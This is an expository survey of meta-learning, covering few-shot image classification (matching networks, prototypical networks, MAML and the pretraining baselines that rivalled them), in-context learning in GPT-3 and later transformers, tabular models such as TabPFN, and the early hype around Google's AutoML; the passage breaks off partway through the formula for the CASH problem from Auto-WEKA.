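The no-free-lunch theorem allows one algorithm to be better than another on the tasks people care about, because those are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible tasks. In real photographs, for example, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and a learner that assumes this will beat one that doesn't. Meta-learning can discover such assumptions from data, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones.

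### Few-shot classification

In the late 2010s, the standard test for meta-learning was few-shot image classification. In an $N$-way $K$-shot task, or episode, a system gets a support set of $K$ labelled images from each of $N$ classes and has to classify a query set of other images from the same classes. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the support set has five images, and random guessing gives 20% accuracy.

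Omniglot and miniImageNet were the two dominant datasets for few-shot classification. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. miniImageNet has 100 ImageNet classes with 600 small images each. Most papers use 64 of these classes for meta-training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing, so no test class appears in meta-training.

Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, trained a network on the kind of task it would later face. Training consists of a long series of episodes. In each one, the network turns images into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compares each query with every support image. With $h$ for the embedding network and $s$ for a similarity measure (cosine similarity in the original), the probability of class $c$ is

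$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} \frac{\exp\, s(h(x), h(x_i))}{\sum_j \exp\, s(h(x), h(x_j))}.$$

The loss on the queries then updates the embedding network. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that training also keeps reassigning the label numbers to different classes. The network therefore can't memorize that a certain breed of dog is class 3, and has to rely on the support images.

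Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, simplified this by averaging the embeddings of each class into a prototype. A query's probability of belonging to a class then depends on its squared distance to the prototype:

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-\|h(x) - p_c\|^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\|h(x) - p_{c'}\|^2)}, \qquad p_c = \text{mean embedding of class } c.$$

Suppose embeddings are single numbers, class A has support images at 0 and 2, and class B has them at 3 and 5. The prototypes are 1 and 4. For a query at 2, the squared distances to the prototypes are 1 and 4, so the probability of A is $1/(1+e^{-3})$, or 95%. A matching network with the same distance measure would give A only 73%, because one image of class B is close to the query. With one image per class, each image is its own prototype and the two methods are equivalent if they use the same distance,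 as *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes.

Both methods are fast because they don't change any weights for a new task. Prototypes also reduce the number of comparisons, which in a matching network grows with the size of the support set.

### MAML

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept gradient descent as the learning procedure and meta-learned only the starting weights. Their method, MAML, works with any model that gradient descent can train. For each task, the inner loop takes one or a few steps from the shared starting weights $\theta$:

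$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{train}}(\theta)$$

The outer loop changes $\theta$ to reduce $L_{\text{test}}(\theta')$, summed over a batch of tasks. By the chain rule, each task contributes the gradient

$$\big(I - \alpha \nabla^2 L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)\, \nabla L_{\text{test}}(\theta').$$

The second derivatives appear for the same reason as in DARTS: moving $\theta$ also changes the step that follows.

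For example, take a single weight and two tasks with losses $\theta^2$ and $3(\theta-1)^2$. To keep things simple, each task has the same loss for training and testing. Joint training minimizes the sum of the two losses, which puts $\theta$ at 0.75, closer to the minimum of the steeper loss. MAML with a step size of 0.1 minimizes the sum after one step. That step turns $\theta$ into $0.8\,\theta$ on the first task, leaving a loss of $0.64\,\theta^2$. On the second task it shrinks the distance to the minimum by a factor of 0.4, leaving a loss of $3 \times 0.16\,(\theta-1)^2 = 0.48\,(\theta-1)^2$. The best starting point is therefore

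$$\theta = \frac{0.48}{0.64 + 0.48} \approx 0.43.$$

Gradient descent makes fast progress on the steep loss, so MAML can start farther from that loss's minimum and closer to the other loss's minimum.

| Method | Starting weight | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| First-order MAML | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| MAML | 0.43 | 1.16 | 0.27 |

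First-order MAML saves computation by leaving out the second derivatives. If the two losses had the same curvature, a gradient step would shrink both by the same factor, and MAML would produce the same starting weight as joint training. In this simple setting, MAML has an advantage only when a gradient step shrinks the tasks' losses by different factors.

MAML's advantage over pretraining can be much larger when the same input has different right answers in different tasks. Finn and colleagues trained small networks to predict sine waves whose height and phase varied from task to task, so a network pretrained on all of them had no consistent function to learn. After fine-tuning on five points from a new wave, the pretrained network fitted the curve badly, while the MAML network fitted it well, even in regions with no points. MAML also adapted much faster than pretraining when simulated robots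 had to run in a new direction or at a new speed. In some of these tests, pretraining was worse than starting from random weights.

In image classification, MAML narrowly outperformed earlier methods. In 5-way 1-shot tests on Omniglot, it reached 98.7% accuracy, compared with 98.1% for matching networks. On miniImageNet, it reached 48.7% with one example per class and 63.1% with five, compared with 43.6% and 55.3% for matching networks. A conventionally pretrained and fine-tuned network reached only 28.9% and 49.8%. The first-order version of MAML scored 48.1% and 63.2%, so the second derivatives made little difference here.

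### Ordinary pretraining catches up

Ordinary pretraining had scored poorly because of a flawed baseline. In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Wei-Yu Chen and colleagues (2019) compared several methods using the same code. Their baseline was an ordinary classifier trained on all the meta-training classes. For each new task, they replaced the last layer and trained the new one on the support images, keeping the other layers frozen. A second baseline used cosine similarity in the last layer. They also tested relation networks, which learn how to compare embeddings instead of using a fixed distance.

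| Method | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot | miniImageNet to birds, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 42.1% | 62.5% | 65.6% |
| Baseline with cosine similarity | 48.2% | 66.4% | 62.0% |
| Matching networks | 48.1% | 63.5% | 53.1% |
| Prototypical networks | 44.4% | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| MAML (first-order) | 46.5% | 62.7% | 51.3% |
| Relation networks | 49.3% | 66.6% | 57.7% |

With five examples per class, MAML led the plain baseline by just 0.2 points. Much of the change came from data augmentation, which earlier papers had left out when training their baselines. Without it, the baseline reached only 54.5%.

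The first two columns show results for small four-layer networks, and the last shows results for an 18-layer ResNet. For the last column, the systems trained on miniImageNet and were then tested on telling bird species apart. The plain baseline scored highest, 14 points above MAML, partly because it trained its new layer for 100 steps while MAML took only a few. When Chen's team let MAML take 100 steps too, its accuracy rose a lot. Meta-training on episodes from a single dataset had not prepared the methods for such a large change in subject matter.

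Stronger baselines followed. Dhillon, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019), in *A Baseline for Few-Shot Image Classification*, fine-tuned the whole pretrained network on each new task. Their second version, transductive fine-tuning, also trained the network to make confident predictions on the unlabelled query images. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, froze the network and fitted a logistic regression to its embeddings. In a variant, they improved the embeddings with self-distillation, which trains a second copy of the network to match both the labels and the first copy's predictions. The table compares these baselines on miniImageNet with MetaOptNet, one of the strongest meta-learning methods of the time.

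| Method | Network | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet | ResNet-12 | 62.6% | 78.6% |
| Fine-tuning (Dhillon) | Wide ResNet | 57.7% | 78.2% |
| Transductive fine-tuning (Dhillon) | Wide ResNet | 65.7% | 78.4% |
| Frozen network (Tian) | ResNet-12 | 62.0% | 79.6% |
| Frozen network with self-distillation (Tian) | ResNet-12 | 64.8% | 82.1% |

Dhillon's 1-shot lead depends on the query images, which MetaOptNet did not use. Transductive fine-tuning is also slow. In one test it took 20.8 seconds per task, compared with 0.07 for a prototypical network. Tian's comparison is cleaner because both methods use the same type of network and have the same information available. Without self-distillation, the frozen network matched MetaOptNet within the margin of error with one example per class and was a percentage point ahead with five. Self-distillation put it clearly ahead, but a similar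 addition might also have helped a meta-learning method.

Tian and colleagues explain why ordinary training works so well on these benchmarks. A class keeps the same identity in every episode, so the small tasks can be combined into one 64-way classification problem. Learning this harder problem forces the network to tell all the classes apart at once. When they kept the tasks separate, with different output layers on a shared network, 1-shot accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.5%. The sine-wave tasks cannot be combined this way because different waves give different outputs for the same input.

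The number of pretraining classes may also matter. Dhillon's team pretrained a network on 7,491 classes from a larger version of ImageNet. Without fine-tuning, it reached 87.2% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks with new classes. The same approach reached 67.5% on tieredImageNet, a benchmark with 351 training classes. The two tests used different classes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more training data.

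### What MAML learns

Raghu and colleagues (2019), in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, found that MAML's inner loop barely changes the lower layers, which compute the features. They built ANIL, a version of MAML that updates only the last layer in the inner loop, and it performed as well as MAML on standard image and reinforcement learning benchmarks. At test time they could remove the last layer and classify by comparing features, without losing accuracy.

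On these benchmarks, MAML works mainly because it learns good features during meta-training, not because it has learned to change quickly. Ordinary classification also produces good features, which would explain why the simple baselines kept up. Raghu's team tested mainly on Omniglot and miniImageNet, where the new classes look much like the old ones. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, which does the opposite of ANIL by freezing the last layer in the inner loop, so the features have to change. BOIL beat both MAML and ANIL when the new tasks used a different kind of image, so changing the features may help when tasks differ enough from earlier ones.

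### Meta-Dataset

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten datasets into a more varied benchmark, including ImageNet, Omniglot, and images of aircraft, birds, textures, fungi and traffic signs. The number of classes and examples varies from task to task. Systems can train on ImageNet alone or on eight of the datasets, and some datasets are only for testing.

Tian's team trained a ResNet-18 on the ImageNet part, froze it, and fitted a logistic regression for each task. This averaged 68.0% across the ten datasets. They compared it with the best result for each dataset from the seven methods and three network types in Triantafillou's paper. Those best results averaged 60.9%, which no single method had reached, so the comparison favoured the earlier work. The frozen network was still more accurate on every dataset except aircraft, where it scored 63.1% against 68.7%.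 The two papers trained their networks differently, so some of the gap may come from a better training method.

### The argument about task diversity

Defenders of meta-learning replied that the popular benchmarks were too uniform to reveal its advantage, and that the comparisons had been unfair. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Curse of Low Task Diversity*, proposed a way to measure uniformity. They feed each task to a fixed network, retrain its last layer, and record how strongly each of the network's weights affects its predictions. These numbers form a vector $v(T)$ for the task. A benchmark's diversity coefficient is the average distance between the vectors of two random tasks:

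$$\text{div} = \mathbb{E}_{T_1, T_2}\big[\,1 - \cos(v(T_1), v(T_2))\,\big]$$

The coefficient ranges from 0 to 1. With a ResNet-18 as the fixed network, it was 0.117 for miniImageNet and 0.100 for CIFAR-FS, a similar benchmark based on CIFAR-100.

Miranda's team then compared MAML with a frozen pretrained network, using the same architecture and optimizer and training both until they stopped improving. On miniImageNet with five examples per class, MAML reached 62.4% and the pretrained network 60.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Results were similar for networks of different sizes. They are good evidence that earlier comparisons exaggerated MAML's weakness, but they do not show that meta-learning helps.

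If the diversity explanation is right, MAML should also win when tasks are more varied. *The Curse of Zero Task Diversity* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, conjectured that this would hold until tasks had so little in common that the no-free-lunch theorem applied. In the first test, which used artificial tasks built from normal distributions, the pretrained network instead pulled ahead of MAML as diversity increased.

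A year later, Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023) ran a larger comparison of pretraining and MAML in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, using 21 benchmarks, including Meta-Dataset. They divided the gap in accuracy by its standard deviation across tasks, a measure on which statisticians usually call 0.2 a small effect. Pretraining was ahead by an average of 0.09 on low-diversity benchmarks, while MAML was ahead by 0.105 on high-diversity ones.

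That pattern fits the conjecture, but the support is weak. The high-diversity average leaves out 18 of the 42 comparisons because the paper classed their gaps as too small to count. With these included, MAML's average lead shrinks to about 0.03. The two groups are also fairly close in diversity, since the coefficient never exceeds 0.19 when measured with a ResNet-18. Results varied far more within the low-diversity group than between the two groups' averages. MAML won by up to 1.0 on aircraft and on birds, while pretraining won by 1.2 on flowers and 1.3 on textures. The diversity coefficient therefore does not capture some property of these datasets that strongly affects the results.

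### Where the dispute stands

On standard image benchmarks, neither approach has a consistent advantage when both use the same network and are trained equally well. *Meta-Baseline* (2020) combines the two by first training an ordinary classifier and then continuing with episodes, in which it compares images with the average of each class.

The choice of training images can matter more than the choice of method. In most few-shot benchmarks, the training and test classes come from the same dataset, so a system may have trained on thousands of similar images before its first few-shot task. *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) tested matching, prototypical and relation networks on eight datasets, including Greek and Egyptian characters, musical notation and medical scans. Compared with no pretraining, training on other classes from the same dataset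 raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 percentage points, while training on a different dataset raised it by 23.8.

The difference was only 2 to 3 points on the two datasets of ordinary photographs, miniImageNet and CIFAR-FS, and much larger on specialized ones such as handwriting. Training was short, however, and longer training might narrow or widen the difference. With pretraining on the same dataset, accuracy in 5-way 1-shot tests on Omniglot was only 62.3%, whereas matching networks had reached 98.1% ten years earlier.

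The case for explicit meta-learning remains strongest where tasks conflict and cannot be merged into one, as with the sine waves and the running robots. Tian and colleagues say that methods like MAML may still be the better choice in reinforcement learning. For image classification, pretraining is the more practical choice when the two approaches perform equally well. Miranda and colleagues acknowledge that MAML is harder to train and needs more memory, and *Beyond Class Tokens* (2025) lists complicated training and heavy computation among the drawbacks of meta-learning on episodes.

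## How in-context learning displaced explicit meta-learning

GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion parameters, was trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text, most of it from the web. It could still pick up many language tasks from a handful of examples, the kind of few-shot learning that methods such as MAML and matching networks were built for.

### GPT-3's two loops

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described GPT-3 as a meta-learner. In their account, pretraining is the outer loop, which adjusts the weights over 300 billion tokens, and in-context learning is the inner loop, which happens while the network processes a single input. They tested GPT-3 with only an instruction (zero-shot), with one example (one-shot), and with as many examples as fit into its 2,048-token input, usually 10 to 100 (few-shot).

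| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |

A short prompt for the symbol task could look like this:

```
c!a.n/d l!e = candle
r.i/v!e r = river
g/a!r.d e/n =
```

GPT-3 outputs a probability for every possible next token. At the last equals sign, its attention layers can draw on the two finished lines, where the right side repeats the letters on the left without the symbols, so the continuation that fits is "garden". GPT-3 adds a likely token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The next prompt starts from the same weights, so nothing from this task carries over.

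In "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on word puzzles, such as unscrambling letters, with 100 examples in each prompt. These puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text, and GPT-3 could rarely solve them from an instruction alone. It did better with examples, so Brown and colleagues concluded that it appears to learn the puzzles at test time. Examples helped much less on TriviaQA, because the answers depend on what GPT-3 memorized in pretraining.

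### The argument that this is meta-learning

GPT-3 fits the meta-learning objective if the learning procedure $A(D;\omega)$ is one pass through the network, with the network's weights as the meta-parameters $\omega$ and the examples in the prompt as the data $D$. The argument then has four premises:

1. Ordinary text contains many small tasks, such as a list of French words with their translations.
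2. A network that uses the earlier pairs in such a list predicts the later ones better. Training it to predict text therefore also trains it to use examples.
3. After training, accuracy on new tasks rises with the number of examples while the weights stay fixed, so the adaptation must happen in the network's activations.
4. The network gets the relation between inputs and outputs from the examples, and does not just use them to identify a task it already knows.

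If all four hold, pretraining is a form of meta-learning that needs no episodes, inner gradient steps or second derivatives. GPT-3's results directly support the claim that accuracy rises while the weights stay fixed. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns new relations or recognizes familiar tasks, and used "meta-learning" for both. They expected the answer to vary by task, since translation must be learned during pretraining, while unscrambling words is probably new to the model.

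### Learning algorithms inside a transformer

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on prompts of the form $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \ldots$, where each $x$ is a list of 20 random numbers and $f$ is a weighted sum with 20 random weights. Every prompt had a new $f$, so the network could not have memorized the tasks. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, reaches zero error after 20.

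The network was trained on 32 million functions, but answering with the best match among them would leave an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 functions performed about as well, although its best match would leave an error of 0.5. Both networks must therefore have learned a general procedure.

von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, worked out what such a procedure could be. Take a linear model $\hat{y} = Wx$ that starts at $W = 0$. After one gradient step on $N$ examples, its prediction for a new input $x$ is

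$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

An attention layer without the softmax can compute exactly this. It multiplies the new input by each example's input and weights that example's output by the result. Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and $\eta = 0.4$. Gradient descent moves $W$ from 0 to 2 and predicts 6. The attention layer adds $2 \times (1 \times 3)$ and $4 \times (2 \times 3)$ to get 30, then multiplies by $0.4/2$, which also gives 6.

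When von Oswald's team trained a layer of this kind on random regression tasks, its predictions matched those of a gradient step almost perfectly. Deeper networks probably do something more efficient. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers with softmax attention can also perform gradient steps. But the 16-layer network they trained matched exact least squares much more closely than it matched a single gradient step.

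All these networks were trained directly on regression tasks, which is explicit meta-training. The experiments show that a transformer can implement a learning algorithm, but they don't show that training on text produces one. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

### Why ordinary data can produce the ability

Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied how in-context learning could arise without meta-training. Their transformers received eight Omniglot characters with labels and had to label a ninth. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, unlike in few-shot episodes, so a network could memorize it. In the test, the characters were new and their labels random, so the network had to use the context.

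In-context learning appeared when the training data had two properties. The characters came in bursts, so that the ninth character had often appeared among the first eight, and there were many different characters, each rare. Natural language has both properties. A surname rare overall may occur ten times in one article, and a network that has not memorized the name can still use its earlier appearances.

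Networks that learned well from context were usually bad at remembering labels in their weights. A single network could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, in about the same proportions as words in many languages. Recurrent networks of the same size did not learn from context on any of this data. Hochreiter's LSTM had learned from context in 2001, but on training tasks designed for that purpose.

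Chan's experiments are good evidence that training on data nobody arranged into tasks can teach a network to learn from context. But the experiments used small networks and images, so they only indirectly support the explanation for language models.

### Recognizing a task or learning it

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models learn the relation between inputs and labels from their prompts. They gave six models, including GPT-3, prompts with 16 examples and replaced the labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets, nearly all the models' scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. The examples seemed mainly to show what kind of text and what answers to expect, while the models had already learned that a favorable review is positive.

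GPT-3's results on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fit this explanation. Accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Several examples made it clear that the answer should be exactly one word, which the passage alone does not indicate.

Explicit meta-training made models even less sensitive to the labels. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 meta-trained to learn from examples in its input, lost less than one point when those examples had random labels. Min and colleagues suspect that meta-training teaches a model to rely on the easiest clues, such as the format.

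Random labels are a mild test, though, because in a task with two classes about half of them are still right. There were also exceptions to the averages, including a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on financial news. Jerry Wei and colleagues reversed every label in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023). In this test, a model keeps its accuracy if it ignores the examples and falls below 50% if it follows them. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, where reversing every answer would have given 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance.

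Larger models also did better with meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", which a model can use only by learning from the prompt how they relate to the inputs. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters and well above chance with 540 billion. Large models can therefore learn new relations in context, but Min's tasks mostly did not require this because their labels had familiar meanings.

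Knowledge from pretraining still limits in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that accuracy on reversed labels rose above chance but levelled off well below accuracy on normal labels, even when examples filled the whole input. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that prompting alone still did poorly on reversed labels, and that fine-tuning the model on prompts with examples worked much better.

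Adding more examples to a prompt does not always help. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), four small open models improved at first and then got worse as examples accumulated, with accuracy dropping sharply beyond 900. A model with 14 billion parameters held up better than one with 7 billion, so these results may not apply to much larger models. Prompting with only three examples matched fine-tuning on 5,000.

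Task recognition and task learning can also happen together. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traced them to different attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. GPT-3 and its successors therefore have the two-loop structure of meta-learning, but how much they learn in the inner loop depends on the task and the model.

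For many uses, it was enough for the model to recognize the task. Earlier few-shot methods needed a collection of similar labelled tasks and a training run for each field, whereas a pretrained language model needs only a prompt.

### TabPFN

Explicit meta-training remained in use for predicting one column of a table from the others, such as whether a customer will repay a loan. Columns mean different things in different tables, so a network can't memorize one relation that works for all of them. Language models can read tables as text, but according to *TabICLv2* (2026) they do worse than networks meta-trained on tables when there is enough training data.

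The best-known of these networks is TabPFN, a transformer whose first version appeared in 2022. Its training data are synthetic. For each dataset, a program draws a random causal model, in which some variables determine others, and generates rows from it. The transformer receives some rows with labels and predicts the labels of the others. *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) gives the training objective, which in slightly simplified notation is

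$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\, \mathbb{E}_{D,\,(x,y) \sim P}\big[\, \ell(\Phi_\theta(D, x),\, y) \,\big].$$

Here $P$ is a random data-generating process, $D$ is a set of labelled rows from it, $(x, y)$ is another row, and $\Phi_\theta$ is the transformer. This is the meta-learning objective again, where the learning procedure is one pass through the network. After training on millions of such datasets, TabPFN needs no further training for a real table. The user supplies the labelled rows and the new rows together, and the network predicts the missing labels in a single pass.

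A small example shows what the network learns. Suppose half the synthetic datasets come from a process that produces the label 1 with probability 80%, and half from one that produces it with probability 20%. If the first label in a dataset is 1, the chance that the dataset comes from the 80% process is 80%. The next label is then 1 with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68.$$

A network trained on many such datasets learns to output 68%, because that minimizes its average loss. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, although nobody programmed the rule into the network. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes TabPFN as an approximation to Bayesian prediction under assumptions that its designers build into the synthetic data. The designers' choices therefore matter much as they do when designing a search space.

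| Version | Year | Largest number of rows | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v1 | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 to 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 at that size | 53 to 58 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

The first version of TabPFN handled only clean numerical data. The second, published in *Nature* in 2025, also handled categories, missing values and outliers. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, the second version was the first model of its kind to beat tuned gradient-boosted trees on standard benchmarks. This method, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, had been the default for decades.

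TabPFN-3 reached a million rows by compressing each row into a single list of numbers before comparing rows. The computation needed for the comparison no longer depends on the number of columns, but it still grows with the square of the number of rows. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) points out that this approach removes training on the user's data but moves the computation to prediction. TabPFN can reduce that computation by processing the labelled rows once and storing the results.

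### Rivals in 2026

Kong and Das (2026) announced Google's competitor, TabFM, in June in *Introducing TabFM*. Google trained TabFM on hundreds of millions of synthetic datasets, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). The same paper describes Mitra, whose synthetic data also come from tree ensembles, and TabICLv2, which is trained with Muon instead of AdamW. TabDPT, which was trained on real tables, has also performed competitively, so synthetic data are not essential.

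On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 ranked above TabFM while using a tenth of the time. It also beat AutoGluon, an AutoML system that tunes and combines many conventional models, in a fifth of the time. Prior Labs, the model's developer, ran these comparisons and reported them in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). On the same benchmark, a slower version that uses more computation per prediction won 57% of comparisons with the best rival of its kind and 96% with the best conventional model.

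Conventional models keep an advantage on harder data. The BeyondArena benchmark includes predictions for later dates and for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. Tuned combinations of ordinary neural networks still did best on both kinds of problem and on very large tables, but TabPFN-3.5 matched them on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

### Meta-learning research in 2025 and 2026

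Some recent research presented as meta-learning studies in-context learning itself. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) develops a theory for networks whose training prompts mix several types of task, such as linear regression and fitting more complicated curves. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) examines in-context learning in world models, which are networks that predict how an environment will change. *Nested Learning* (2025) extends the term "in-context learning" to any model that adapts to its context, whatever its architecture or training objective.

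Older lines of meta-learning research continue as well, including learned optimizers such as Celo2 and comparisons of matching and prototypical networks.

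## AutoML products and the claim that AI would replace machine learning experts

Six months after Zoph and Le's first paper on architecture search, Google's chief executive presented their work as an answer to the shortage of machine learning experts. Over the next three years, companies, analysts and journalists made claims about how much of an expert's work software would soon take over. Most of the tools that people used for automated machine learning came from elsewhere and were less ambitious.

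### The claims

Sundar Pichai announced Google's AutoML project at the company's developer conference in May 2017. In a blog post, *Making AI work for everyone*, he wrote that designing neural networks took so much time and expertise that only a small community could do it. Google had shown that neural networks could design other neural networks. Pichai hoped that within three to five years, hundreds of thousands of developers would be able to design new networks for their own needs.

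Researchers were already using the name AutoML for a yearly workshop that began in 2014. Frank Hutter of the University of Freiburg, one of the workshop's founders, was still pointing out in 2023 that "Google did not invent NAS or AutoML" (slide in Hutter, 2023, *A Decade of AutoML*).

Some press coverage went further than the results. Futurism's *Google's AutoML* described a system that had matched Google's experts at image recognition and beaten them at speech recognition. The speech recognition task was actually next-word prediction on Penn Treebank, where part of the gain came from using a larger network. Cade Metz was more cautious in the *New York Times* article *Building A.I. that can build A.I.* (2017), writing that Google might soon "partly take the humans out" of building AI systems. The researchers were less excited. Le and Zoph laughed when MIT Technology Review asked them, in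 *Why Google's CEO Is Excited About Automating Artificial Intelligence*, whether they were about to put themselves out of a job. The method was still too expensive for most companies.

In his early 2018 slides, *Systems and Machine Learning*, Jeff Dean, the head of Google Brain, gave the current recipe as "Solution = ML expertise + data + computation". On the next slide, he asked whether it could become "Solution = data + 100X computation". According to Hart (2018), in *Transcript of Jeff Dean at ScaledML 2018*, Dean estimated that 10,000 organizations were using machine learning in real products, while 10 million had data that suited it. He wanted to get the human "out of the loop for solving every new problem", and described architecture search as the technique for doing so.

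Later in the talk, Dean said that automatic exploration works when there is a good measure of something people really care about. A benchmark such as ImageNet comes with a measure already chosen, but in a business, choosing one is often part of the expert's job.

In the best-known forecast, the consulting firm Gartner (2017) predicted that software would automate "more than 40 percent" of data science tasks by 2020. Gartner said that the same work would need fewer data scientists, but that every advanced project would still need at least one or two. The trade site Telecoms.com reported the forecast on the same day under the headline *AI set to replace data scientist jobs now too* (2017). People sometimes remember Gartner's figure as "most" tasks, or the prediction as a forecast about jobs.

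### Cloud AutoML

Google began marketing AutoML on January 17, 2018, when it unveiled Cloud AutoML (Jonathan Vanian, *Fortune*, 2018). The first service, AutoML Vision, let customers upload labelled photographs through a drag-and-drop page and get back an image classifier.

Google's launch post, *Cloud AutoML*, promised less than Dean's equation. It said the service would help companies with limited expertise build their own models and would make experts more productive. It reported better accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR than "generic ML APIs", which are ready-made recognition services, but did not compare the service with networks built by experts. Of the three customers it quoted, Disney was already building models with the service, Urban Outfitters was evaluating it, and the Zoological Society of London hoped to use it to label wildlife photographs.

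According to the post, the service combined architecture search with transfer learning and could produce a simple model "in minutes". A new search on the scale of NASNet's can't have been run that quickly, so the customer probably received a pretrained network, perhaps one whose architecture an earlier search had found, with its last layers adapted to the new photographs.

### What experts spend their time on

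Critics objected in 2018 that choosing an architecture is a small part of a machine learning practitioner's job. The practitioner first has to work out which business problem a model could help with and what data will be available when it runs. They then have to collect the data, join tables that use different conventions, and deal with missing or wrong entries. After training, somebody has to build the model into a product and watch for changes in the incoming data. Many projects fail because nobody in the company uses the result, which a better model does not fix.

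These steps are also hard to separate. Strange errors in a trained model often reveal a fault in the data, so the practitioner has to go back and clean it. A tool that takes a finished table and returns a model handles only one pass through this loop.

Suppose choosing and tuning models takes 20 days of a 100-day project. Software that did this part instantly and perfectly would shorten the project to 80 days, making it 1.25 times as fast. More computation could not shorten it further as long as people do the rest by hand.

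The critics also doubted that each new problem needs its own architecture. Fine-tuning a pretrained network works well with little data, while a new architecture normally has to be trained from scratch. They suspected a commercial motive too, since Google sells computing power. MIT Technology Review had similarly noted that the project suited Google's effort to catch up with Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing. Dean was a co-author of ENAS, which in February 2018 cut the GPU time for a search by a factor of thousands, so it seemed odd to plan for a hundredfold increase in computation.

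The point about architectures has held up well, as most developers now start from pretrained models. The rest of the job does limit how much time AutoML can save, but that doesn't show whether software can do the modelling as well as an expert. The older AutoML tools were built to do that, mostly for tabular data.

### Auto-WEKA

WEKA is a free collection of machine learning programs that was popular with beginners, who had to choose among 39 classifiers. *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) automated this choice together with the choice of hyperparameters. Choosing a classifier first and tuning it afterwards can miss the best option. For example, tuning might reduce a random forest's error from 9% to 8%, and that of a support vector machine, another standard classifier, from 12% to 6%. Someone who compared them at their default settings would choose the forest and end up with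 an error of 8% instead of 6%.

Thornton and colleagues called the joint problem CASH, for combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization:

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \arg\min_{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} L\big(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, D^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\big)$$

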